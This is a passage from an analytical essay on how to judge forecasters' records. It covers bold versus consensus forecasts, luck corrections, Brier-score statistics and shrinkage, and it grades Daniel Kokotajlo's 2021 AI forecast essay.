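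The best-known case in the study is Sung Won Sohn, then the head of a Californian bank. He visited a jeans producer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and decided that people must have more money than the statistics implied. He raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while other economists expected both to fall. He was right, and came first in that year's survey after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

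Sohn's later results make the story less clear. CSU Channel Islands (2012), which he had since joined, announced that he placed third out of 52 for his 2011 forecasts, after reaching the top five in 2010. The National Association of Realtors lists him among the five economists whose forecasts for 2024 came closest. That makes four top-five finishes in roughly 20 years, when someone placing at random among 55 would expect about two. One jeans producer is weak evidence about the American economy, but Sohn says he talks to businesses of all kinds around the world, and he might learn something from many such conversations that isn't in the official figures.

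### Limits of the survey evidence

Three years is a short period for studying rare outcomes. Denrell calls the forecasts quarterly, while Keohane says the *Journal* ran the survey every six months, which would give at most seven rounds. Every economist faced the same few surprises, so one or two unexpected moves in interest rates or inflation may account for many of an analyst's six successes.

The cutoff for an "extreme" forecast also depends on the size of the number being forecast. If the average forecast for an interest rate is 1.5%, a forecast above 1.8% is extreme, but if the average is 5%, a forecast has to exceed 6%. The study may therefore count quite small disagreements as extreme when rates are low.

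A reviewer on Daily Speculations, a website about markets, questioned the study's correlation of 0.53 between economists' success at predicting extremes and their average error. He thought some of it would appear by chance, since people who often stray far from the average will usually have large errors. He also wondered why a study published in 2010 had stopped at 2005. His first objection is partly right, but it is also close to the point Denrell and Fang were trying to make. If economists strayed from the average because they knew more, they should have had smaller errors, and in this survey they generally didn't. Still, a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in average error, so some bold economists could still have been good forecasters.

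Denrell preferred this survey to television punditry because he thought its economists had no reason to be optimistic. But the *Journal* publishes a ranking, so some of the extreme forecasts may have been deliberate gambles on coming first.

Average error may also be the wrong measure for someone who uses the forecasts. If each surge in inflation would cause the company a £50,000 loss that it could prevent for £10,000, acting on the careful economist's 20 predictions gains it £600,000. Acting on the overreactor's 200 predictions gains the same amount, because weak evidence is followed by a surge 20% of the time, which is the break-even rate. If the precaution costs £5,000 instead, the overreactor's predictions are worth £1.6 million and the careful economist's £700,000.

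The overreactor looks valuable here only because the careful economist gives a yes or no. If the careful economist said "20%" after weak evidence, the company could act on that too and would gain the same £1.6 million. The *Journal* collected single-number forecasts, so the study can't show whether the cautious economists had noticed the same risks and judged them too unlikely to mention.

Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs has been both bold and accurate. He was among the very few forecasters to expect a surge in US growth in 2021, and his average errors on the main economic variables were consistently smaller than those of the consensus, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Goldman Sachs chief economist wins Blue Chip Forecasting Award* (2025). The school was announcing his third award for accuracy, so he is not a typical bold forecaster, but his record is hard to reconcile with Denrell's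 claim that successful bold predictions are not evidence of competence.

### Company analysts who leave the herd

The strongest evidence for boldness comes from analysts who forecast company earnings. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified these analysts' forecasts as bold or herding and found that the bold ones were more accurate. Klement, in *Catching up with contrarians*, puts the difference in average error at five percentage points. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger broker, and less likely if they followed many industries.

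In this research, a forecast is bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share. An analyst who raises a forecast from $0.98 to $1.02 is bold, but one who cuts a forecast from $1.05 to $1.02 is herding, although both now forecast $1.02. Neither forecast would count under Denrell and Fang's rule, which here requires a forecast above $1.20 or below $0.80.

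The studies conflict less than they first seem to, because they define boldness differently. Clement and Tse count forecasters as bold when they have just moved away from the crowd, probably because they learned something. Denrell and Fang include anyone who is far from the crowd, however long they have been there.

The two groups also work with different information. An analyst who follows a handful of companies can learn things about them that other analysts don't know, and Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts contain more of this private information. Economists who forecast inflation mostly read the same official statistics. An economist whose forecast is 20% away from the others has more likely misread the statistics than found something new in them.

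Feedback may also contribute, because companies report earnings every quarter and analysts soon learn which hunches to trust. But it probably isn't the main explanation, since economists in the *Journal*'s survey also found out within months how their forecasts had turned out.

Even among company analysts, boldness doesn't help everyone. *Balancing Act* studied analysts with less access to private information than their rivals and found that herding made their forecasts more accurate. Investors reacted less to those forecasts, presumably because they contained little new information. *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2021) cites three other studies in which herding improved the quality of forecasts. A scorer who rewards boldness for its own sake would therefore encourage it in analysts who would do better to copy their better-informed rivals.

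*Social learning and analyst behavior* (Kumar, Rantala and Xu, 2022) found that analysts were more likely to make a bold forecast about one company when other analysts had recently made similar forecasts about other companies that they also covered. For example, an analyst who covers an airline and an oil producer might turn pessimistic about the airline after other analysts turned pessimistic about the oil producer. *Past Mistakes and Bold Moves* (University of Miami, 2020) reports that learning from others in this way moves analysts' forecasts closer to the actual earnings 67% of the time.

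Klement, using a 2019 version of the same research, thinks one or two bold analysts tend to be right and the rest then follow them. If so, the first bold forecast deserves most of the credit, and the later ones add little evidence that boldness works.

A contrarian with a mediocre record may still improve the group's forecast. *Classifying Forecasts* used machine learning to sort analysts' forecasts into five types, including contrarian, herding and independent ones. The consensus was more accurate when it contained a greater variety of types. This fits Budescu and Chen's method of judging people by how much they improve the crowd's forecast, but it doesn't justify following the contrarian alone.

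### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock's study of political experts ran much longer, for almost 20 years, and collected more than 80,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock usually offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it. The experts divided ten points among the three, and Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination.

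The experts did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Neither years of experience nor working in the question's field made a clear difference, but how people thought did. Tetlock took his names for two styles of thinking from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things and combine them, even when they conflict. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong* quotes Tetlock's description of the high scorers as "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess".

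Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. The hedgehogs' weaker discrimination is the more serious problem, because a listener can correct for overconfidence but not for a forecaster's failure to tell which outcomes are likely.

Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from mistakes. After a surprise, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a surprise should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have ended at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. On some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Someone who reacts like this will keep making the same bold forecast after it has failed several times.

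A hedgehog will still sometimes be right about something that nearly everyone else missed, because a theory applied everywhere will occasionally fit. Suppose a hedgehog gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of two others, while a fox gives the same outcomes 40%, 30% and 30%. Under the log score, the hedgehog's favored outcome has to happen about 61% of the time for the hedgehog to match the fox's average score. A single success looks brilliant but doesn't show whether the hedgehog is right that often. Keohane adds that the experts most in demand were the boldest and the least accurate, so the public probably heard more about the hedgehogs' successes.

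### Recessions the consensus missed

The average of a group's forecasts is usually hard to beat, though recessions are a large exception. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 experimental treatments, and 96% of them did worse than the group's average forecast.

Ahir and Loungani, in *There will be growth in the spring*, counted 88 recessions (years in which a country's output fell) across countries from 2008 to 2012. They checked whether the average professional forecast had, by September of the year before, predicted each one. It had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009. For 2010, after the scale of the crisis had become obvious, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries and were right about three. They then missed most of the recessions of 2011 and 2012. An earlier paper by Loungani on the 1990s called the record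 of failure "virtually unblemished".

Official bodies did no better than private forecasters. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made almost identical forecasts. In August 1990, a month into an American recession, Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, told colleagues that people who thought one had begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong".

Part of this failure comes from the way economists state their forecasts. Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a normal year and shrinks by 1.5% in a recession. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession will forecast the weighted average, 1.65% growth, and won't predict a fall in output until the chance of recession passes 67%. The consensus forecast can therefore be positive even when forecasters see a substantial chance of recession.

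That doesn't excuse forecasts made when the recession was already under way. Ahir and Loungani found that for recessions in rich countries between 1989 and 2008, forecasters lowered their growth forecasts slightly from around the middle of the year before, but made the large cuts during the recession year. When a banking crisis came with the recession, the forecasts were still much too high in December. Forecasters revised their figures every month but never by enough, which looks like the underreaction to strong signals that Augenblick and colleagues found elsewhere.

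Ahir and Loungani suggest that forecasters may lack the information to predict recessions better, may cling to their earlier views, or may fear for their reputations, since a false alarm can hurt a forecaster more than a missed recession. Whatever the cause, the absence of a recession from the consensus forecast is weak evidence that none is coming, so someone who warns of one shouldn't lose much credibility merely for being alone.

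Warnings still have to be selective. According to Scientific American, the economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. That would be a detection rate of 100%, since it predicted all five recessions, but a hit rate of 56%, since only five of the nine predictions were right.

### Roubini before and after 2008

Nouriel Roubini, one of Bezemer's twelve, shows how hard it is to judge a person by a few famous calls. In 2006 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, a jump in the price of oil and a severe recession. Many in the audience dismissed him as a crank, but by the end of 2008 he was one of the best-known economists in the world.

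Keohane lists three forecasts Roubini made afterwards. In October 2008 Roubini said hundreds of hedge funds were about to fail and the government would have to close the markets for a week or two, but it didn't. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year just under $80. In March he said the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115, up 23.5% on the year.

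These three forecasts are too little evidence for Keohane's suggestion that Roubini's foresight may be no better than the average person's. Keohane chose them to make a point, and Roubini made all three within six months, based on the same view that the crisis would get much worse. They are therefore closer to one mistake than to three. Similarly, the related claims in Roubini's 2006 warning are closer to one success than to several.

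The verdict also depends on how sure Roubini was. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the consensus gave the recession 10% and each of the three later events 20%. If Roubini gave all four 60%, he trails the consensus by 0.29 in total log score, because the three misses outweigh the hit. If he gave them 40%, he leads by 0.52. A fair score would need the real probabilities, which Keohane's article doesn't give, and everything else Roubini predicted before and after 2006.

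### When boldness signals information

Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) explain in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* that the strength of a success as evidence of skill depends on how many times more likely skilled people are to achieve it than unskilled people. This is a better rule than Denrell's earlier remark that competence can't be judged from successful bold predictions. If half of the skilled people and only 5% of the unskilled people succeed, and the groups are the same size, 91% of the successes belong to skilled people. Correct bold forecasts are often much weaker evidence of skill because unskilled forecasters attempt so many more of them.

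A third economist in the invented example would pass the test. This one has excellent contacts and gets strong evidence of a surge in 60 quarters instead of 20. The surge arrives in 48 of those 60.

| | Well-informed economist | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of a surge | 48 | 52 |
| False alarms | 12 | 148 |
| Quarters wrong in total | 64 | 196 |

The two are almost impossible to tell apart by their correct predictions alone, but the overreactor raises about 12 times as many false alarms as the other.

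If the record is too short to compare false alarms, it helps to ask where the unusual opinion came from. An analyst who changed a forecast because of a recent conversation with a company's suppliers may well know something that the consensus doesn't. An economist who read the same figures as everyone else and reached a very different conclusion probably doesn't, especially if they made the same call last year and were wrong.

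The recession forecasts suggest an exception. When the consensus reacts too slowly to strong public evidence, someone who reacts correctly will look bold even without private information. In that case the consensus should already be moving towards the bold forecast. If growth forecasts have been falling for several months, a forecaster who says they will fall much further deserves more attention than one who predicts a sudden boom.

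## Telling skill from luck

Anyone who searches enough records will find some that are excellent by luck. If 1,000 people each make three independent calls, each with a 10% chance of coming true, on average one person will get all three right and about 27 others will get two. The person with three hits has no false alarms, so even a scorer who looks beyond the dramatic events will find nothing wrong with the record.

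Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 are skilled and that their calls come true 40% of the time. On average, 0.64 skilled people and 0.99 of the others will get all three calls right. Someone who does so therefore has a 39% chance of being skilled, up from 1%. That makes the person worth following, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

The best correction is to test the person on new questions. Over 20 more calls, a skilled person would average eight hits and an unskilled person would average two. The scorer has to leave the original three hits out of the new count, because they are why this person was chosen.

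A listener who can't wait can adjust for the number of forecasters examined. Statisticians commonly call a result significant if luck would produce one at least as good less than 5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides that 5% by the number of things examined. For 1,000 people the threshold is 0.005%, so three hits from three (a 0.1% chance) fail the test and five from five (0.001%) pass. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used the same correction to compare the writing of good and bad forecasters, dividing 5% by 30 to get a threshold of about 0.17%.

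In the worked example, the selective forecaster had eight hits from 20 calls. If the consensus was right to give each event a 10% chance, luck would produce eight or more hits in about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 calls. That result is significant if the listener picked the forecaster from a group of 100, but not from a group of 1,000. If 1,000 people each guessed on 20 such calls, there would be a one-in-three chance that at least one of them would do as well.

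Luck could also explain the best record among the 68 market commentators graded by CXO Advisory. David Nassar came first, with 68.2% of his 44 forecasts right. If each of the 68 made 44 forecasts, with a 47% chance of getting each one right, at least one would do as well as Nassar about a quarter of the time.

Often nobody knows how many people were in the search. A viewer who sees a successful forecaster on television can't tell how many others the producers would have invited if events had gone differently. Shared opinions also complicate the count. If the 1,000 people belong to ten camps of 100, and everyone in a camp makes the same three calls, then 99% of the time nobody gets all three right. The rest of the time, usually one whole camp does, and its 100 correct records are no more evidence of skill than a single one would be.

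### How far luck can move a Brier score

When two people forecast the same questions, MacKay shows how large a gap luck could create between their Brier scores. If they state $q$ and $q'$, and $X$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the gap on that question is:

$$(q-X)^2-(q'-X)^2=(q-q')(q+q'-2X)$$

Only $X$ depends on chance. If the event has a true probability $p$, the variance of the gap is $4p(1-p)(q-q')^2$. Nobody knows $p$, but $4p(1-p)$ can't be more than 1. So if the two people's probabilities typically differ by $\delta$ (the root mean square difference), the standard deviation of the gap in their average scores over $N$ independent questions is at most:

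$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The selective forecaster and the consensus differ by 30 points on 20 questions and by 7.5 points on the other 80, so $\delta$ is 0.15. Over 100 questions the bound is 0.015. The selective forecaster's lead of 0.0225 is only 1.5 times that bound, whereas MacKay treats a gap of about two standard deviations as good evidence of a real difference.

The bound is cautious because it assumes that every event is as uncertain as a coin toss. If the true probabilities are instead midway between the two forecasts, at 25% for the 20 calls and 6.25% for the rest, both forecasters have the same expected score. The standard deviation of the lead is then about 0.012, and the observed lead is about 1.9 times that.

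This looks weaker than the one-in-2,400 result because it is harder to show that the forecaster's probabilities were better than the consensus. Eight hits from 20 are strong evidence that those events were more likely than the consensus thought, but the forecaster could have noticed something real and exaggerated it enough to score no better than the consensus. If the true chance was 25%, eight or more hits would come up about 10% of the time.

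Luck can also hide skill. Even with exactly right probabilities, the selective forecaster will trail the consensus after 100 questions about 4% of the time.

A forecaster whose probabilities are right has an expected lead of $\delta^2$. Dividing this by the bound gives $\delta\sqrt{N}$, so the number of questions needed falls quickly as the disagreement grows:

| Typical disagreement | Expected lead if the forecaster is right | Questions for a lead of two standard deviations |
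|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 |
| 15 points | 0.0225 | 178 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 45 |

Even with this many questions, the lead will be less than two standard deviations about half the time. The table is still encouraging for anyone scoring minority calls, because these are large disagreements by definition. On the 20 minority calls alone, the selective forecaster leads by 0.09 against a bound of 0.067, a ratio of 1.3. Adding the other 80 questions raises the ratio only to 1.5.

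MacKay applied a similar test to the York football tournament, which he had won by 0.002. He estimated that the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is at least about 0.02, and concluded that he had probably been lucky. He thought the scores could place the leading players only to within three to five positions.

### Why the best forecaster may not win

In a tournament with many contestants, the winner can be someone the best forecaster would usually beat. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The best contestant knew every true probability. The worst missed each one by 30 points, too high or too low at random, and the others were spread evenly between them.

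The winner was most often around 100th in ability, and the very best contestants never won. Yet the 100th contestant, who missed every probability by 10 points, would lose to the best one 87% of the time in a two-person contest.

The best contestants all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Those ranked around 100th in skill do slightly worse on average, but their errors differ. In a large field, some of them will have erred mostly in the direction of what happened, so the prize goes to a good forecaster with lucky errors.

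The result depends on how accurate the leaders are. When even the best contestant missed by 15 points, ability did raise the chance of winning, though the winners were still less concentrated among the most able contestants than Aldous thought people would guess. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real ones read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so he doubts that his model realistically describes an actual tournament.

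*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used forecasts that 57 people had made for the 64 matches. The researchers assumed that one contestant's probabilities were correct, simulated 10,000 contests of a given length, and repeated this for other contestants and lengths. They concluded that telling two very good forecasters apart would take hundreds of matches, more than most people would be willing to forecast.

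A simulation by a Metaculus employee, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, found that a real difference in skill could fail to reach significance more than half the time, even with 100 questions. A commenter reasonably suggested that the simulated difference was small. If two forecasters are so close in skill that 100 questions can't separate them, a listener loses little by choosing the worse one.

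### Small leads over a market

A good market is harder to beat than an average contestant, so leads over it tend to be small. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated how many predictions it would take to detect such a lead. They designed a contest in which AI systems forecast events traded on Polymarket, a betting site, and each system is scored by how much better its average Brier score is than the market price's.

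They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, with a 5% risk of crediting a system that had none. For a lead of $\alpha$, the number of independent predictions needed is:

$$n \approx \frac{0.139}{\alpha^2}$$

The formula assumes that the system typically differs from the market by 15 points and that the events are as uncertain as coin tosses. Under those assumptions, 348 predictions are needed to detect a lead of 0.02, and 1,392 to detect a lead of 0.01. Leads of 0.008 down to 0.003, the range in the simulated results, need roughly 2,200 to 15,500. In that simulation, three systems with real information about the events led the market by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 predictions, but none of the leads was significant.

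The selective forecaster also differs from the consensus by 15 points, and the formula gives 275 questions for a lead of 0.0225. Around 200 would probably be enough, because the outcomes of rare events vary less than coin tosses. A columnist who makes one scoreable forecast a week would need about four years to reach 200 and more than 40 years to reach 2,200.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the markets where a system clearly disagrees with the price. Their formula implies that larger disagreements increase the statistical error, although they say the opposite. The suggestion can still work, because the expected lead of a forecaster who is right grows with the square of the disagreement, while the error grows only in proportion to it.

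### Ten calls about one recession

All these calculations assume the questions are independent. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten events, including a rise in unemployment, a fall in house prices and several bank failures, which will all happen if there is a recession and not otherwise. Each has a 10% chance. If the events were independent, the chance of getting all ten right by luck would be one in ten billion. But they all depend on the recession, so the chance is 10%, the same as for one call.

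Most related events are less closely tied than this. If every pair among $n$ equally likely outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, the hit rate is about as informative as one based on this many independent calls:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten calls with a correlation of 0.1 between them are worth about five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and with 0.9 they are worth 1.1. Making more calls about the same event adds little evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, even 1,000 calls are worth only two independent ones.

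The selective forecaster's record would look much weaker if several calls concerned the same event. Suppose the 20 calls concerned five possible crises, with four calls about each, and two of the crises happened. The forecaster would still have eight hits and 12 false alarms. But if the consensus gave each crisis a 10% chance, someone who picked five by guesswork would get at least two right 8% of the time, compared with 0.04% for at least eight hits from 20 independent calls.

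A scorer should therefore group calls that depend on the same event before looking at the outcomes, and report the number of groups beside the number of calls. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend a similar adjustment when several markets concern the same election. Grouping takes judgement, since nearly everything in an economy is connected to some extent and measures of AI progress tend to rise together. If the scorer isn't sure how broad the groups should be, it is worth calculating the result with both broad and narrow ones.

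### Evidence that skill lasts

If good records came only from luck, the leaders in one period would be no better than anyone else in the next. The Good Judgment Project tested this in its forecasting tournaments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes how the project put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams, which then did significantly better than all the other groups.

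About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second, and the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). If luck alone had decided who reached the top 2%, we would expect only about 2% of them to reach it again.

Sources differ on how far the superforecasters fell back towards the average. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, wrote in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the group defied expectations by staying highly accurate two years in a row. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some decline. Both could be right, because a group can keep a high average while some of its members drop out of the top ranks.

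Part of the elite teams' later success may have come from teamwork, because their members shared more news and asked one another more questions than people in other groups. Aldous notes that if picking the top performers identified ability less well than the project assumed, the case for its training methods becomes stronger.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later US government tournament that had no such elite teams. They split each season's questions in half by settlement date, then compared each person's accuracy across the two halves.

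| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average questions answered per person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between halves, simple measure | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Correlation after adjusting for difficulty and timing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlation using a model from educational testing | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The simple measure compares each person with others who answered the same question. The model from educational testing also gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from weak ones. The correlations were higher in 2019, probably in part because each person answered more questions. Even at the highest correlation, 0.66, accuracy in one half accounted for only about 44% of the variation in the other.

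Himmelstein and colleagues also gave the forecasters tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. These helped predict accuracy before anyone had a record, but past performance predicted it better once as few as 20 questions had resolved. In the 2018 season, the most useful part of an early record was the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated their views. Past accuracy became more useful after about 40 questions.

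A single forecast is much weaker evidence of skill. Zong and colleagues ranked users of Good Judgment Open by the score of their first forecast, adjusted for difficulty. Of the top 100, 62 belonged to the better half of forecasters overall, compared with the 50 expected by chance. A program that read only the written explanation of each user's first forecast, without knowing the outcome, correctly identified between 64 and 67 forecasters from the better half.

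The same paper shows why forecasters selected on past results need to be tested on new data. It compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters, ranked on their whole records, and found that the best group did better year after year. But those years were part of the records used to choose the groups, so some gap would have appeared even if everyone were equally skilled. A fair test would choose the groups from the early years and compare them only in the later ones.

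Small studies don't always detect skill. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* tested public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the scores of the nine people who entered two tournaments were barely correlated between the two. Nine people are too few to outweigh the larger studies, but the result suggests that one short contest may reveal little about skill.

Forecasters in the large tournaments mostly predicted world events that would be settled within months. The results show that some people forecast such events better than others, but they don't measure minority calls separately. Someone who forecasts rare events years ahead gets less feedback and has fewer chances to show skill.

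### Pulling a short record towards the average

An unusually good record probably contains some good luck, so the best estimate of the person's skill lies between the record and the group average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Himmelstein and colleagues describe a score as a person's true level plus random error. If a share $r$ of the variation between people's scores comes from true differences, the adjusted estimate is:

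$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + r \times (\text{record} - \text{average})$$

The correlation between two equally long halves of a record gives a rough value of $r$ for one half. If the correlation is 0.36, a scorer should keep only about a third of a person's distance from the average, and if it is 0.66, about two-thirds.

Longer records need less shrinkage. For a hit rate based on $n$ independent calls, a common choice is:

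$$r = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of calls at which the record and the group average deserve equal weight. This invented example uses a group whose calls come true 20% of the time on average, with $k$ set to 20:

| Record | Hit rate | Weight on the record | Adjusted hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hit from 1 call | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| 2 hits from 5 calls | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| 3 hits from 3 calls | 100% | 13% | 30% |
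| 8 hits from 20 calls | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 hits from 100 calls | 40% | 83% | 37% |

A forecaster with three hits from three calls has almost the same estimated hit rate as one with eight from 20. If a precaution would cost a company £13,000 and prevent a loss of £50,000, it is worth taking when the estimated hit rate is above 26%. The company should act on the next call from either of these forecasters, but not yet on one from somebody with a single hit.

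A $k$ of 20 is plausible for ordinary tournament questions. In the 2019 season, people answered about 27 questions in each half, and the simple measure had a correlation of 0.54, which implies a $k$ of about 23. The 2018 figures imply about 12. These estimates are rough because some people answered far more questions than others and the correlations are for accuracy scores, not hit rates. For calls about rare events, luck probably plays a larger part, so $k$ should be higher.

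The average should come from everyone who made similar calls. An average of only famous forecasters would be too high, because many of them became famous through a hit. If the average and $k$ describe all 1,000 people in a search, the adjusted estimate already allows for the search, and the scorer doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. Related calls still have to be grouped first. If the eight hits from 20 calls amount to two hits from five once grouped by crisis, the adjusted hit rate falls from 30% to 24%.

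## AI forecasts that can already be graded

Most public forecasts about AI lack a probability, a record of what others expected at the time, or both. A scorer can still mark many of them right or wrong, and a few surveys and bets allow the fuller scoring used in the worked example.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the future of AI. He began with a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened. He expected reality to depart from the story quickly. He added that anyone who later held this against him should produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that had proved more accurate.

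The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which marks 35 claims from the forecast's sections on 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or near misses, and seven were wrong. (The post prints totals of eight and six for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) The share marked right fell from seven of nine claims for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The marking took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

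The newest grading, in Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), also covers the later years. Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who judged his own claims. In the shorter assessment in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo got everything right except the dates of US chip export controls and of AI success at the board game Diplomacy, and a wave of propaganda he predicted that never came.

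None of these graders was fully independent. The Astral Codex Ten grader was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, and the 2025 grader changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, another member of Kokotajlo's team.

This table gives some of the essay's main claims:

| Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
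| 2023 | Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| 2024 | No model is much bigger than those of 2023 | Disputed |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong |
| 2024 | Hype fades and growth in chatbot users slows | Wrong |
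| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes widespread | Mostly wrong, but hard to measure |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Largely happened in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers get better answers by running models for longer | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right, in Kokotajlo's view |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Right, and probably too low |
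| 2026 | The internet splits into separately censored territories | Wrong |

Grades depend heavily on the grader, as the claim about model size shows. The 2025 grading listed it among the most impressive predictions, but Collier pointed out that developers did train some bigger models in 2024.

Kokotajlo's forecast about export controls may have been right. He wrote that the US and China would be in a "full-on chip battle" in 2024, and they were. He was wrong only if readers take 2024 to be the year he expected the controls to begin.

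The board game Diplomacy is hard for a program because players have to negotiate. Kokotajlo expected expert play in 2025, but an AI called Cicero was already playing well against humans in 2022. He told Collier that Cicero's opponents didn't know they were facing a program and might have exploited it if they had. If Cicero counts, he was right that AI would reach this level by 2025, but his date was about three years too late.

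If these two dates were errors, Kokotajlo expected both events too late. His predictions were also slightly too cautious about what AI would be able to do, according to the 2025 grading. People usually suspect forecasters like him of the opposite error, expecting everything too soon.

The propaganda claim failed, though it is hard to say by how much. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising. If the forecaster himself can't tell whether a claim failed, the wording was too loose to score. His related prediction of a divided internet was more specific. He imagined a Christian coalition with its own email, social network and payment system, and nothing like that appeared.

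The propaganda claim probably wasn't a minority call either. Collier recalled that in 2021 even people who were fairly sceptical about AI worried about misinformation. The claim should count against Kokotajlo's overall accuracy, but not against his record on minority calls.

### How much credit the 2021 essay deserves

It is hard to say what the consensus was on the rest of the essay, because nobody surveyed opinion on these claims in 2021. The best evidence is an exchange in which a commenter, Thane (2025), asked Kokotajlo whether a well-informed insider would have found the story slightly boring at the time. Kokotajlo remembered that various people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI thought it seemed about right. He was hardly in a minority among them, but almost every line was a minority call relative to the general public, few of whom had ever talked to a language model.

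This means that much of his advantage came from belonging to a small group that was paying attention to the right technology. Thane suspected as much, and Kokotajlo replied, reasonably, that this is how people generally make unusually good predictions. Someone who relied on him in 2021 had access to the views of a whole group of insiders. But far more people follow AI closely today, so his next forecast may add less to what others already think.

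The 35 claims are also correlated, since many depend on language models becoming a popular product. Using the formula from the section on luck, they are equivalent to about eight independent claims if the correlation between each pair is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3.

Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated. The 2025 grading used difficulty ratings instead, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prediction with no trend to go on. Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. The grader multiplied correctness by difficulty, and Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, compared with 2.50 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier study. The grader called this comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A difficulty rating is also weaker than a recorded consensus, because someone assigning it in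 2025 has to remember how things looked in 2021.

The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where the technology was heading, but much weaker evidence for his view that human-level AI was close. He later said that many readers who thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away had also found the story plausible. If people with very different long-term views would have accepted the same story about 2022 to 2026, its accuracy can't show which of them is right.

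The 2025 grading also tested whether a language model could extract and grade the predictions. The author had found 33 predictions in the essay by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted 29, of which the author considered 23 valid. The model graded only the claims for 2022 and 2023, and its marks for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the author's by 0.75 on average. It also invented a prediction about 2030 and graded it. The model could not search the web, so a newer one with better tools would presumably do better, but the scorer would still need to check its list against the original text.

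### Why graders disagreed about Kurzweil

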